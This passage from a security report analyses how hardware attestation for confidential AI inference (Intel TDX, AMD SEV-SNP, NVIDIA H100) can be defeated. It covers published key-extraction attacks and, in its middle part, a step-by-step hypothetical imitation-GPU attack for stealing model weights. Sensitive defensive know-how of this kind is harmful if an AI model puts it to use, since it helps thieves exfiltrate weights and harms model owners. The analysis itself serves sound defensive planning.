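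The attacker in TEE.fail had to borrow a GPU report from another computer, but this operator does not, so measures that tie the CPU and GPU reports together wouldn't catch him. The VM can put a hash of the GPU report in its CPU report, and a verifier could correctly record that the devices are bound together. Trusted I/O would not help either, because the processor really would be paired with the GPU next to it. The false statement is about the VM's software, which the GPU cannot inspect.

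The operator could also let the approved VM run and obtain the weights key from the model owner with an accurate report. He could then turn on debugging and copy the weights from the VM's memory before or after they went to the GPU. With DDRop, a later check would also look normal, because the operator restores the VM's settings.

### Why revocation does not help, and what a patch can fix

If an attacker steals a key, the maker can make every copy useless by revoking one certificate. DDRop and Mior don't involve a stolen key. If the maker discovered which processor an attacker had misused, it could block that machine by revoking the processor's certificate, but the attacker could repeat the attack on another server of the same type, whose certificate is still good.

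The maker might also never find out, because a misused server may produce reports for a single machine in its usual location, whereas a stolen key can turn up in many places at once.

However, one misused server could supply false reports to people elsewhere whose computers have no protected memory, because a rogue VM can include any public key in its report. A verifier that accepts only known processors would stop those people unless the misused server was on its list, but it would not stop a customer who misuses the server that the model owner approved. A misused server can no longer supply new false reports once it goes offline or receives an effective patch.

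Mior can be patched. The Hacker News reported that AMD lists corrected SEV firmware dated 12 August 2026 and planned to send server makers platform firmware containing a fix in December, with fixes for embedded chips to follow. Operators get the update from their server maker in a new BIOS. A dishonest operator has no reason to install it, so the model owner has to reject reports that list older firmware. The version in the report should still be accurate, because Mior corrupts the memory table and the VM's measurement, not the security processor's firmware.

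AMD may need more patches after this one. Two earlier attacks by some of the same researchers, Fabricked and RMPocalypse, also corrupted the Reverse Map Table during start-up. Mior exploits a separate flaw, and AMD's fix for Fabricked did not prevent it.

DDRop works because the processor doesn't check whether data from memory is fresh, and no patch can add that check to existing processors. As with TEE.fail, TCB recovery does not help, and a fix probably requires new hardware. To detect stale data, the processor would need a trustworthy record of the latest version of each block, which takes time and memory to maintain. According to Sakurai, Intel discontinued the better-protected PC version of SGX partly because of performance.

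Intel might still be able to block the published method of forging reports. The TDX module is software, so Intel could in principle change it to read each new page table back from memory and confirm that the entries are empty. An attacker could then look for other writes to drop, since the processor would still accept old data as current.

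## Broken security processors: AMD and NVIDIA precedents for leaking a device key

DDRop and Mior need no stolen key, but a leaked H100 identity key would be valuable to a forger, and NVIDIA could not replace it. NVIDIA has published too little for outsiders to judge how well the H100 guards that key. The best available evidence is what happened to other small security processors that start from a boot ROM, run signed firmware and have access to a secret in the fuses.

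Researchers have extracted endorsement keys from three generations of AMD server processors. They have also taken control of security processors in several NVIDIA chips, but no account of those breaks reports the extraction of a device identity key.

### AMD in 2019: old firmware with a valid signature

Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, examined the security processor in Naples, the first generation of AMD's Epyc server chips. Naples supported SEV, the predecessor of SEV-SNP. Each chip had one Chip Endorsement Key (CEK), which the firmware computed from a secret fused into the chip. The key stayed the same for the life of the chip.

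The researchers found a flaw in how the firmware checked signatures. The flaw let them install modified firmware that could read the security processor's private memory, and they extracted the CEKs of three Epyc chips. As proof, they published a signature over their paper's title, which anyone could check against AMD's certificate.

The attack needed little equipment. An attacker with physical access could write the modified firmware to the motherboard's flash chip with a programmer. Some motherboards also accepted it through their normal update tools, which work remotely. AMD had already fixed the flaw, but the chip would load any older firmware with a valid AMD signature, so an attacker could reinstall the vulnerable version.

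AMD told the researchers that it could change a fuse setting to make chips reject everything signed with the old firmware key. The researchers checked ten firmware files from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had done so. Stolen keys would have remained usable even after the change, because the CEK did not depend on the firmware version.

Buhren and colleagues described two ways to use a stolen CEK against a machine other than the one it came from. A dishonest cloud company could present a server without memory protection as a genuine SEV machine. An administrator could also pose as the destination for a migrating VM, and the original server's security processor would encrypt the VM's memory with keys that the administrator could unwrap. The second attack works even if the original server has no security flaw.

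### AMD in 2021: a $30 circuit board

For SEV-SNP, AMD introduced the VCEK, which depends on the firmware version. In simplified form, the boot ROM derives a seed *s*₂₅₅ from the fuses, for the highest possible version number, and computes the seeds for lower versions by repeated hashing:

*s*ᵥ₋₁ = *H*(*s*ᵥ).

The hash *H* is one-way, so an old seed does not reveal newer ones, as with Intel's versioned keys. Only the boot ROM is supposed to have access to *s*₂₅₅.

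This protects against bugs in old firmware, but it relies on the boot ROM to reject firmware that AMD has not signed. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren, Jacob and colleagues (2021) defeated that check with voltage glitching, in which an attacker briefly lowers a chip's supply voltage to cause an error. A drop at the right moment made the boot ROM accept the researchers' public key as AMD's, and therefore accept firmware they had signed. They labelled this firmware as version 255, and the boot ROM provided the secrets for that version. From these they calculated the VCEKs of a third-generation Epyc chip for every possible combination of firmware versions, including versions AMD had not yet written. They also extracted CEKs from all three generations they tested.

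The attacker needed physical access to the motherboard, as well as a microcontroller board that cost about $30 and a flash programmer that cost about $12. Preparing one system took less than four hours, and the attack then ran automatically. Each attempt took about three seconds, and between one in 500 and one in 800 succeeded. The average wait for a success was between 13.5 and 46.5 minutes, depending on the chip.

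The attacker can do all this at home on a chip they bought, then forge reports for a machine that has no protection. Buhren, Jacob and colleagues concluded that a valid signature no longer proved that a report came from a genuine AMD system. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave no official statement.

They proposed deriving the keys from a hash of the firmware instead of its version number. An attacker could still glitch the chip, but the chip would then derive keys for the attacker's firmware, and those keys would be useless for impersonating AMD's firmware. However, every firmware update would change the keys, even one that fixed no security flaw.

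### AMD in 2026: the same secret, by software

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, removed the need for physical access. They attacked Milan, the third Epyc generation and the first to support SEV-SNP. AMD had mentioned a firmware-decryption flaw in a 2021 security bulletin without giving technical details. Shen and Qin identified the flaw and used it to run their own code on the security processor.

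Control of outdated firmware should have yielded only the keys for outdated versions. However, AMD had protected the sensitive fuses against reading but not properly against writing, and Shen and Qin found two ways to exploit this. One burns the attacker's own public key into the chip, which then accepts malicious firmware with a high version number. The other uses a side channel to recover the root seed bit by bit. Either way, the attacker can forge reports for any firmware version.

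The attacker needs control of the host and the ability to replace the firmware in its flash chip, which the server's remote management controller can provide. SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand this kind of attacker. Shen and Qin reported the two parts of the attack to AMD in January and April 2026 and have published the source code.

AMD uses a different root key for each processor generation, so verifiers can exclude the affected chips by no longer trusting Milan's root key. A model owner who accepts only AMD hosts to avoid forged Intel reports should also exclude these chips.

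### Tegra X1: the firmware failed, but the fused key stayed hidden

NVIDIA's Tegra chips combine processor cores and a GPU for consoles, cars and other embedded devices. The Tegra X1 runs the Nintendo Switch. A flaw in its boot ROM that became public in 2018 let hackers take over the console early in start-up, and Nintendo could not patch the ROM of consoles it had already sold.

Nintendo responded by running more of the start-up checks on a Falcon, a type of small processor that NVIDIA has used in many products. This Falcon had its own hardware secrets and, as hexkyz (2021) explains, derived a key unique to each console.

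vbe0201, in *How Not to Provide Secure Access to a Secret*, describes how hackers defeated it. The Falcon's signed code copied data into its working memory and took the length from a table that nobody had authenticated. An attacker could therefore supply too much data and take control of the program. Several people found this flaw independently. Nintendo could not retire the faulty code, because the Falcon had no way to revoke a signature.

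The hackers obtained keys that protected later stages of the firmware. They also read a hardware secret shared by every Falcon of this type, which an incorrect access setting had left exposed. The Falcon derived a per-console key from a fused private key. The hackers could already obtain the derived key, because the firmware passed it to the main processor by design, but vbe0201 reports that they could not read the fused key. The hardware let firmware calculate with the fused key without reading it, and this protection held even after the hackers had compromised the firmware.

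### Tegra X2: from a glitch to a permanent flaw

The next chip, the Tegra X2, went into driver-assistance and entertainment systems in cars. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) used cheap equipment to re-enable a hidden bootloader that NVIDIA uses for factory testing and disables with fuses before shipping. The bootloader ran with the chip's highest privileges, and the researchers read out the boot ROM and the keys that decrypt later firmware.

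NVIDIA reproduced the experiment, confirmed that the X2 and earlier chips were vulnerable, and said that all its newer Tegra chips had countermeasures. Bittner and colleagues were critical that the attack had worked at all, since smartcard makers had started protecting their chips against such faults around 2000.

In December 2025 the security researcher Amber Katze presented a complete break of the X2's secure boot at the hacker conference 39C3. According to Red Hot Cyber's *NVIDIA Tegra X2 Vulnerability* (2026), Katze wanted to revive the Magic Leap One, a mixed-reality headset that had become almost unusable when its maker shut down a server. Katze induced faults to extract the boot ROM and then found a serious flaw in its USB recovery mode. Exploiting the flaw requires access to the device's USB port, and NVIDIA cannot fix the flaw with an update. Later chips do not have the worst of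 these vulnerabilities.

Neither account mentions a device identity key, but both the X1 and the X2 show why glitching is dangerous even if it is slow and unreliable. One successful glitch lets researchers read the hidden boot code. They can then search that code for a flaw they could exploit on every chip of the same design without glitching.

Recent Tegra software has also had secure boot flaws. ONEKEY's *Secure Boot Bypass on NVIDIA Jetson for Linux* describes one that exposed a disk-encryption key to someone with physical access. NVIDIA fixed it with a software update, which could not have fixed a flaw in the boot ROM.

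### CMP 170HX: control of an A100-class chip

The closest precedent for the H100 is the CMP 170HX, a cryptocurrency-mining card with the same chip as the A100, the H100's predecessor. NVIDIA severely limited the card's computing speed and memory. When demand for mining cards collapsed, owners had a strong reason to remove the limits.

King of Computer Media's *Best-value modded AI card appears! NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card cracked* (2026) reported on a June paper by Jon Pry of Arizona State University. Pry used software alone to take over the card's Falcon in its most privileged mode, without NVIDIA's signing keys and without opening the card. The flaw was in a bootloader that NVIDIA had signed. As on the Tegra X1, trusted code copied data without checking a length that the attacker could set. The bootloader had a standard defence against such overflows, but the reference value used to detect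 them was in writable memory, so the same overflow could change that value too.

*FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026), presented at a hacker conference in Germany on 13 September, describes a related attack. NVIDIA ships the firmware for this chip in two versions, one encrypted with a production key and one with a debug key. The debug version used weak encryption in which repeated data produced repeated ciphertext, and its key was a simple variation on a well-known constant. The debug key let Krohn's team read the firmware but did not unlock the card directly. In the firmware, they found an overflow in the module that loads other firmware, and they used it to take control.

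Krohn reports unlocking the card's full computing speed and 64 GB of memory. Neither account mentions a device identity key, and the chip is one generation older than the H100's confidential mode. The attackers wanted a faster card and had no use for such a key, so their not extracting one is weak evidence that it would have been hard.

The accounts differ on where the limits came from. Krohn concluded that the card's firmware imposed them, while King of Computer Media says that NVIDIA set them in the fuses and Pry used registers that override the fuses. If the second account is right, code with enough privilege could override some fuse settings on this chip. The H100 also relies on fuse settings to control debugging and block revoked firmware. NVIDIA has not said whether privileged firmware can override those settings.

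### Which weaknesses could recur in the H100

The H100 does not have the boot module that Krohn's team broke on the CMP 170HX. On GPUs of the A100's generation, the driver had to load firmware through several stages on two processors. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the H100 replaces these stages with a single request to the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). Gu and colleagues describe the H100's three main security engines as RISC-V processors rather than the older Falcons, so flaws specific to the Falcon's memory may not carry over.

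| Weakness | Where researchers used it | What is known about the H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessable debug key or leftover test mode | CMP 170HX, Tegra X2 | The report covers the fuses that control debugging, but NVIDIA has not said which secrets a debug mode could reach |
| Boot ROM flaw | Tegra X1, Tegra X2, AMD Milan | The H100 still starts from a boot ROM, and NVIDIA could not patch a flaw in it |
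| Voltage glitch | Three AMD generations, Tegra X2 | NVIDIA claims countermeasures for newer Tegra chips; no test of an H100 appears in these studies |
| Old firmware with a valid signature | AMD Naples and Milan, Tegra X1 | Fuse settings can block versions that NVIDIA has revoked |
| Overflow in signed firmware | Tegra X1, CMP 170HX | The faulty loader is gone, but other signed code still processes data from the driver |

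The last weakness is perhaps the most likely to recur. Anyone who owns an H100 can write their own driver for it. Gu and colleagues found that the GPU's loader allocates memory for the firmware based on the driver's description of how much it needs. The FSP also has to interpret messages from the driver. NVIDIA may check all these values correctly, but trusted code that handled such values carelessly caused the failures on the Tegra X1 and the CMP 170HX.

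Voltage glitching is harder to assess. NVIDIA filed a patent for a circuit in which separately powered parts of a chip monitor each other's voltage and raise an alarm, but it has not said whether the H100 contains this circuit. Buhren, Jacob and colleagues considered the circuit promising but warned that it might miss some glitches. An attacker can also cause faults with electromagnetic pulses, without touching the power supply.

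Newer, more open designs also have flaws. *Mjolnir* (2026) lists vulnerabilities that AI agents helped to find in Caliptra, the open-source root of trust that NVIDIA helped to develop. One flaw allowed debugging on a production chip if the fuse that should identify the authorised key was blank. Another let an attacker bypass secure boot by changing firmware after the chip had checked it. Researchers could find these flaws because Caliptra's code is public. They are not flaws in the H100, but similar mistakes in NVIDIA's closed firmware could go unnoticed for much longer.

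### Using a key without reading it

On the Tegra X1, the fused key stayed hidden because firmware could use it but not read it. If the H100 works the same way, an attacker who controlled the relevant security engine might still be unable to copy the identity key.

However, the attacker may not need a copy of the identity key, which signs the certificate for the GPU's attestation key. If the attacker's code could get the hardware to sign even one certificate for an attestation key the attacker had created, the attacker could use that key and certificate to sign reports on any computer, which would be almost as valuable as having the identity key itself.

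Whether this is possible depends on what the hardware will sign. A careful design would certify only keys that the chip itself generated from measurements the running firmware could not change. This would also achieve what Buhren, Jacob and colleagues wanted from AMD, because malicious firmware would then receive a certificate that did not match the one for NVIDIA's firmware. The H100 mixes firmware measurements into its attestation key, but NVIDIA has not published the rules for certifying that key.

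### Leaks at the factory

An attacker could also steal the identity keys in the factory, before NVIDIA destroys its copies. Someone who compromised the system that installs the keys might obtain thousands at once without defeating any protection on the chip.

NVIDIA has failed to keep some of its signing material secret. In *NVflash FALCON_GSP ready to be used*, a thread on the hardware site TechPowerUp, an administrator recognised a certificate on a Windows program as one that had leaked when hackers broke into NVIDIA. That certificate was for signing software and could not have signed an attestation report, so the leak is only a partial precedent for the loss of a device key.

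### How likely is a leak?

As of December 2026, none of these NVIDIA cases includes the extraction of a device identity key. Gu and colleagues' 2026 overview of attacks on NVIDIA GPUs covers electromagnetic and cache side channels, code injection and weak isolation between users, but no theft of an identity key. An extraction may still have been described elsewhere or kept secret, since a thief who planned to forge attestation reports would have good reason not to publish.

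The H100 has been on sale since 2022, which counts slightly in its favour. Its design also avoids some known mistakes, and its price has kept it away from most of the hobbyists who took apart the Switch and the CMP 170HX. That price will fall as data centres replace their H100s and sell the old ones. An attacker can then destroy several cheap cards while practising, because forging attestations takes only one working key.

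AMD's record is the more worrying precedent. After the first extraction, AMD redesigned its endorsement key and restricted the root secret to the boot ROM, but researchers still extracted it twice, once with about $42 of equipment and once with software alone. No one has published a comparable test of the H100, so we can't use these cases to estimate how likely its keys are to leak. But a model owner who will rely on H100 reports for years should plan for at least one identity key to leak.

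## What one leaked GPU identity key would allow

An attacker who copied one H100's identity key, through a firmware flaw or a breach at the factory, could pass off an ordinary program as a confidential GPU if the model owner's verifier accepts any genuine H100. An owner who followed every recommended check would then send the program the model's weights. Nobody is known to have extracted such a key or built such an imitation, but published accounts of the design and NVIDIA's driver code show fairly clearly how the attack would work.

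### A hypothetical attack with an imitation H100

The attacker needs full control of a server whose CPU supports confidential VMs. A dishonest customer with a self-hosted server has that control. The attacker does not need a GPU or a stolen CPU key. The VM runs the approved image exactly as the model owner built it, and the CPU report is true.

1. The attacker generates a new key pair and signs a certificate for it with the stolen identity key. He now has an attestation key of his own whose certificates lead up to NVIDIA's root. He also copies the real GPU's identity certificate, which is not secret.

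2. He writes a program that behaves like an H100 on the PCIe connection and has the hypervisor present it to the VM as a graphics card. Hypervisors routinely give VMs simulated disks and network cards in the same way.

3. The VM starts, and the NVIDIA driver inside it finds the card. The program accepts the firmware that the driver sends and discards it. When the driver opens an SPDM session, the program presents its certificates, completes the Diffie-Hellman exchange and signs it with the new attestation key.

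4. The verifier sends a nonce, which the driver passes to the program. The program puts the nonce in a report, fills in the measurements that NVIDIA's reference manifests list as correct, and signs it.

5. The verifier accepts both reports. In the design that Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, in *Seamless Attestation of Intel® TDX and NVIDIA H100 TEEs*, describe, the key broker then releases the model's decryption key directly into the VM.

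6. The VM decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the trip to the GPU, and puts them in the staging buffer. The program decrypts them there.

The last step works because the program took part in the key exchange, so it has the shared secret *S* and can compute all 44 session keys, including those that protect the weights.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what the company's verifier checks in step 5. Besides the certificates, signature, nonce and measurements, the result includes the GPU's model, whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is off. The attacker can pass all of these checks by signing the right values. The certificate's revocation status is the only result the attacker can't control, and NVIDIA will report it as "good" until it learns of the theft.

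Writing the program would be the hard part. Once the session is open, the driver sends the GPU a long series of commands, which the program has to answer well enough for the driver and NVIDIA's CUDA software to load a model. Much of that software is closed source, although Gu's team decoded 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's development kit.

The attacker could avoid much of this work by buying an H100 and placing the program between it and the VM. The program would pose as a GPU to the VM and as a driver to the GPU, decrypting and re-encrypting all traffic between them. The model would then run normally while the program copied the weights. NVIDIA's driver code has an optional setting that makes the driver present its own certificate to the GPU, but this is unlikely to stop an attacker because anyone can download the driver.

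Larger models are harder to steal this way because they run on several GPUs. Intel's attestation service accepts up to eight GPUs in one request, and its sample result gives each a different device identifier. One leaked key supplies only one identifier, so an attacker using it to imitate eight GPUs would presumably show the same identifier eight times. NVIDIA's list of claims includes no check for duplicates, so the model owner would have to check for them. On an eight-GPU Hopper server, the attacker would also have to pass attestation for the switches.

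Trusted I/O would also make the attack harder. The CPU would encrypt the PCIe link in hardware, so the attacker would probably have to build the imitation GPU as a physical card.

Intel's service will also check a GPU report alone, and anyone holding the leaked key could pass that weaker check from a laptop.

### Whether the session and the report share a key

If the session and the report could come from different devices, the attack would not need a stolen key. An attacker could complete the SPDM handshake with a made-up key and forward a report from a rented H100. An honest driver is supposed to prevent this by getting the session and the report from the same GPU.

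NVIDIA's *SPDM Object Module*, a source file from about 2024 in its open driver, shows most of the process. The driver negotiates algorithms with the GPU, fetches its certificates, and opens the session using the certificates in the GPU's default slot. Under the SPDM standard, the GPU signs the key exchange with the private key that matches its certificate. The signature shows that the device at the other end holds that key.

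The driver does not yet know whether the certificate is NVIDIA's, because the function that should check the certificate chain always returns "true". According to a comment in the code, the verifier is responsible for this check, and NVIDIA replaced the standard function to avoid compatibility problems. The driver also does not request a summary of the GPU's measurements during the handshake. Until the verifier completes its checks, the driver has an encrypted connection to a device it has not identified.

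An answer on NVIDIA's developer forum, in *Why SPDM session must be established before GSP-RM boots*, gives the same order of events. The driver sets up the session early because it encrypts all later boot commands, and the verifier authenticates the GPU after boot. Asad and Grunseid write instead that the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates. That does not fit the code, in which the driver can retrieve the session's master secret as soon as the session exists. They may have had in mind the "ready" state, which keeps programs off the GPU until software in the VM has accepted the GPU. The early session does no harm if the VM waits for the verifier's decision before sending anything valuable.

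This arrangement is safe only if the verifier checks the same certificates that the driver used for the handshake. Otherwise, a borrowed report could pass even with an honest VM. Two pieces of evidence suggest that the certificates are the same. The driver reserves space for only one attestation certificate chain per GPU, and in *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, the NVIDIA engineer explained that a single attestation partition signs the GPU's SPDM messages, including both the handshake reply and the report. That the certificates match is still an inference, because the general driver code leaves fetching them to functions written for each GPU generation.

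It also assumes an unmodified driver, which only the CPU report can confirm. A developer in the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* altered the kernel driver, and the GPU's measurements still passed.

If the inference is right, a borrowed report does not work against an honest VM, so the attacker needs a stolen GPU key. Once he has one, the link between session and report no longer stops him, because he can sign both with the same false attestation key.

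### What a thief could forge with each key

The identity key is one of several keys a verifier relies on. The damage from stealing it depends on what it is allowed to certify.

| Stolen key | What the thief could forge | How many devices it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation key | Sessions and reports for one GPU, limited by the firmware identifier in its certificate | One GPU's identity, usable on any number of computers |
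| Device identity key | New attestation keys, and so reports listing any firmware | One GPU's identity, usable on any number of computers |
| Provisioner CA key | Identity certificates for GPUs that do not exist | Unlimited invented GPUs, and doubt about every real GPU that this authority certified |
| Model CA key | New provisioner authorities | Unlimited invented GPUs, and doubt about every real GPU under this authority, apparently one model |
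| Root key | New authorities for any model | Every device whose certificates lead to that root |
| Manifest-signing key | Lists of "correct" measurements, but no reports | Every GPU on the driver or firmware versions the false lists cover |
| Signing key of NVIDIA's remote attestation service | Results stating that a GPU passed, with no report behind them | Every GPU, for model owners who rely on those results |

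According to NVIDIA's list of claims, the H100's attestation certificate carries a firmware identifier, as on NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 network card, and the verifier rejects a report that does not match it. An attestation key stolen through a firmware bug should stop working once verifiers reject that firmware version, at least if the identifier covers the faulty part. But a thief with the identity key can write any identifier into a new certificate.

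NVIDIA has published less about how it protects the certificate authorities (CAs) above the GPU, but it describes the equivalent keys for the security chip in a switch tray. According to NVIDIA (2026), the company manages the root centrally and keeps the next authority's key at its headquarters, while the provisioning authorities that certify devices have multiple instances for its manufacturing facilities. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists at least two of these for one switch tray. If GPUs follow the same pattern, one stolen provisioner key would cast doubt on only part of a model's production. But it would also be the CA key closest to the factory floor, and a thief could use it to invent a new GPU for every attack, so a verifier looking for repeated identifiers would find none.

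If someone stole a CA key, the keys inside real GPUs would still be secret. NVIDIA keeps the public half of each identity key, so it could in principle certify the same GPUs again under a new authority.

The manifest-signing key is less useful alone. It cannot sign a report, and the H100's secure boot would still reject firmware without NVIDIA's signature. A thief could use the key to make a verifier accept an old, vulnerable firmware version that NVIDIA had once signed. The thief would also have to get the false manifest to the verifier, which normally downloads manifests from NVIDIA. IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API* shows that NVIDIA publishes manifests by product and version, such as one for driver 535.104.05 on the H100's chip. A single false manifest would apply to every such GPU on that version.

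A thief with the signing key of NVIDIA's remote attestation service would not need a GPU report. The service checks a report and returns a signed token with the result. If the machine being checked passes this token to the model owner, the thief can substitute a token he signed himself. This is harder if Intel's service contacts NVIDIA's directly, as Yeluri and colleagues recommend, because the thief would have to intercept that connection. A model owner who verifies reports locally does not depend on the tokens, but Intel's local option still gets its manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA.

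Only some stolen keys would expire soon enough for waiting to help. In Intel's sample result, the manifest certificates expire in late 2027, but the GPU's certificate chain expires on 31 December 9999.

### Why one leak is enough

A verifier that accepts any genuine GPU trusts every identity key of the accepted type, so an attacker can choose which one to steal. The WireTap researchers exploited a similarly open policy when they joined Secret Network's test network with a forged SGX report. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, they demonstrated their attack against four blockchain networks in all and recommended that such networks stop letting arbitrary parties join as trusted machines.

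Let *p* be the chance that any one GPU's key leaks over some period, and *N* the number of GPUs the verifier would accept. A given key stays secret with probability 1 − *p*. If leaks are independent, all *N* keys stay secret with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one leak is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If *p* = 1 in 100,000 and *N* = 100,000, then (0.99999)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.37, and *P* is about 63%. Both inputs are illustrative. Nobody outside NVIDIA has the data to estimate *p*, and NVIDIA may not have it either. The table uses the same *p* for different numbers of GPUs.

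| GPUs the verifier accepts | Chance of at least one leaked key |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.008% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

To keep the risk below 1% with 100,000 GPUs, NVIDIA would have to keep *p* below about 1 in 10 million. Protection that seems excellent for one GPU can therefore be poor for a verifier that trusts the whole fleet.

The independence assumption is certainly wrong to some degree. A factory breach or a boot ROM flaw could expose thousands of keys together. Suppose, as an extreme case, that either every key leaks or none does. If each key still has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is also only 1 in 100,000, but the leak would compromise every GPU. Real risks are a mixture. If a common flaw has probability *q* and the other leaks are independent, the formula becomes

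*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)ᴺ.

Setting *q* = 5% raises the result only from 63% to 65% for 100,000 GPUs, but from 0.008% to about 5% for eight. A shared flaw therefore accounts for almost all the remaining risk to an owner who trusts only a few machines.

The formula also treats leaks as accidents, but an attacker can keep trying. If a laboratory method extracts the key from one H100 in ten and destroys the others, an attacker who buys ten second-hand cards has a 65% chance of getting at least one key. With twenty cards, the chance is 88%.

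Also requiring a CPU report does not reduce the risk from an attacker who controls a suitable server. Such an attacker can combine a stolen GPU key with an honest CPU, or a stolen CPU key with a borrowed GPU report. If each fleet had an independent 63% chance of at least one leak, the chance that at least one fleet had a leak would be about 86%. In practice, the CPU is now the easier target, given how often Intel's keys have been stolen. A GPU key would become more valuable if model owners restricted which CPUs they accepted or if Intel fixed its memory encryption.

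### Stored files and recorded traffic

An attacker with a stolen SGX sealing key can decrypt files that an enclave saved before the theft, sometimes years before. The H100 has no documented equivalent of this key. Its 44 session keys protect only communication with the VM, and the card's permanent memory holds firmware and settings. When a model owner stores encrypted weights on a disk, the VM decrypts them with a key from the broker, without using the GPU's identity key.

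The GPU holds unencrypted weights while it works. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the IBM and Ohio State team, explains that the GPU's SEC2 processor can trigger a reset that deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before the host can see it. Someone who steals the identity key after the reset finds no data on the card to unlock.

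The H100 also recomputes its attestation key instead of storing it, so an attacker cannot get the key by unsealing a file, as is possible with SGX.

Recorded traffic should stay secret too, a property called forward secrecy. An attacker with an interposer on the PCIe connection could record the encrypted weights and steal the GPU's key later, but that key would not decrypt them, because the identity and attestation keys only sign. The secret *S* depends on random numbers that the driver and the GPU are supposed to discard. NVIDIA's driver enforces forward secrecy by allowing one Diffie-Hellman session and no sessions based on a pre-shared key, a secret both sides would have stored in advance. The driver can export the session's master secret only once, and then erases it from the SPDM software's memory.

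Despite forward secrecy, a future quantum computer that could break elliptic-curve cryptography could recover *S* from a recording of the handshake, because the driver uses an ordinary 384-bit curve. Forward secrecy also doesn't protect against theft of the session keys themselves. Some systems replace these keys regularly to limit how much a stolen key exposes, but according to NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* for the 580-series driver, single-GPU confidential mode on the Blackwell B200 did not yet support this. A key stolen from a long-running session on that release could expose everything it had protected since the session began.

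A leaked GPU identity key therefore puts existing data at less risk than a leaked sealing key does. The danger is to future sessions, in which the attacker can impersonate the GPU.

### Why an owner cannot replace stolen weights

A leaked password becomes worthless once its owner changes it, because the server no longer accepts it. Replacing a leaked encryption key helps only in part. A model owner can encrypt the weights again under a new key, but this protects only copies of the newly encrypted files.

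Anyone with stolen weights and enough computing power can run them, copy them, or train them further to remove the safeguards, all without a server's approval. The stolen copy works as well as before even if the owner revokes the GPU's certificate, changes the broker's policy and encrypts the files again. Training a replacement model is expensive and does not stop the thief from using the stolen one.

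The theft can also be quick. At the 10 GB per second that Asad and Grunseid measured on a B200, the VM would take about eight seconds to send a model large enough to fill the H100's 80 GB of memory. The attacker needs the forged identity to work only once, so revoking the key a day later would protect other models but not this one.

The commercial loss shrinks over time, since a model that leads its field today may be ordinary in a year or two. But a model that can help someone attack computer networks or design a weapon keeps that ability even after a better model appears.

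## Revoking keys across a fleet: Intel's list and NVIDIA's status service

When a key is stolen, the chip maker can tell verifiers to stop accepting the key's certificate. Intel did this in November 2025 in response to a bot that the TEE.fail researchers had set up to forge SGX and TDX quotes, using a genuine key they had extracted from an Intel processor. Intel updated its revocation lists and asked everyone running a verifier to make sure their copy dated from after 2 pm Pacific time on 9 November.

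That was twelve days after TEE.fail became public. A verifier with the updated list should now reject every quote the bot produces. Intel offered the update through three versions of its online service, so operators with older verification software could also get it.

### Why an old list kept accepting the forgeries

Revocation does not change the stolen key or its certificate. The signature on a forged quote still verifies, and the certificates still lead up to Intel's root. The verifier learns of the revocation only by looking for the certificate's serial number on Intel's list. In simplified form, it accepts a quote if

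Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) = true and *serial* ∉ *L*,

where *L* is the verifier's own copy of the list. Intel can update the list on its servers, but it can't update copies that other people have saved.

The bot came with a sample tool for verifying its quotes. The download included a copy of Intel's list from before the revocation, and Intel warned that the tool would keep accepting the forged quotes. The same quote could therefore pass in this tool while failing a check against the updated list.

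Verifiers may save a copy of the list to avoid downloading it for every check and to keep working when Intel's service is down. Such lists normally include the date the next one is due, and a careful verifier rejects a list after that date. Intel's notice does not specify how long verifiers should accept a saved copy.

Letting the machine under inspection supply the list would be more dangerous, because an attacker would supply the old list, which still has Intel's genuine signature.

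### Whether an affected Intel processor can get new keys

Revoking the bot's certificate protected verifiers but did not settle what happens to a processor whose key has leaked. The current owner may not be responsible for the leak. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a question on Intel's forum, Elod pointed out that an attacker could extract the key while a server was offline, or long before someone bought the processor second-hand, and use it much later.

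Elod asked Intel which recovery procedures it supports, whether they need a full TCB recovery, and how long they take. He also asked whether an owner could combine these procedures with a physical inspection and then lock the server away. As of 29 November 2025, nobody had replied. Intel's security notice on TEE.fail does not mention new keys.

The way Intel derives its keys suggests that Elod's plan could work. TCB recovery gives a patched processor a new PCK, which a thief cannot calculate from the old one. If the owner had secured the server before the update, nobody could attach an interposer to steal the new key. Intel would still have to certify the new key, and verifiers would have to reject the old one. Intel has not publicly confirmed that it would certify a new key for a processor with a known leak, so a cautious buyer has to treat such a processor as permanently unfit for attestation.

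### How NVIDIA checks one certificate at a time

NVIDIA's verifier asks an online service about each certificate instead of downloading a list. The service uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), an internet standard. According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, it opened in July 2023 for the H100's device certificates and the certificates on its driver and VBIOS manifests, and NVIDIA added the switches between GPUs in August 2024. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes the exchange:

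1. The verifier sends the certificate's serial number, with two hashes that identify the authority that issued it. It can also send a nonce.

2. The service returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown". It adds the period for which the answer is valid and signs the response.

3. The verifier checks the signature. If it sent a nonce, it also checks that the response contains the same number.

Someone with a leaked identity key can create any number of attestation keys, but the certificate for each one depends on the GPU's identity certificate. Once NVIDIA revokes the identity certificate, all those attestation keys should fail. NVIDIA can't just wait for the identity certificate to expire, because the expiry date in Intel's sample result is 9999.

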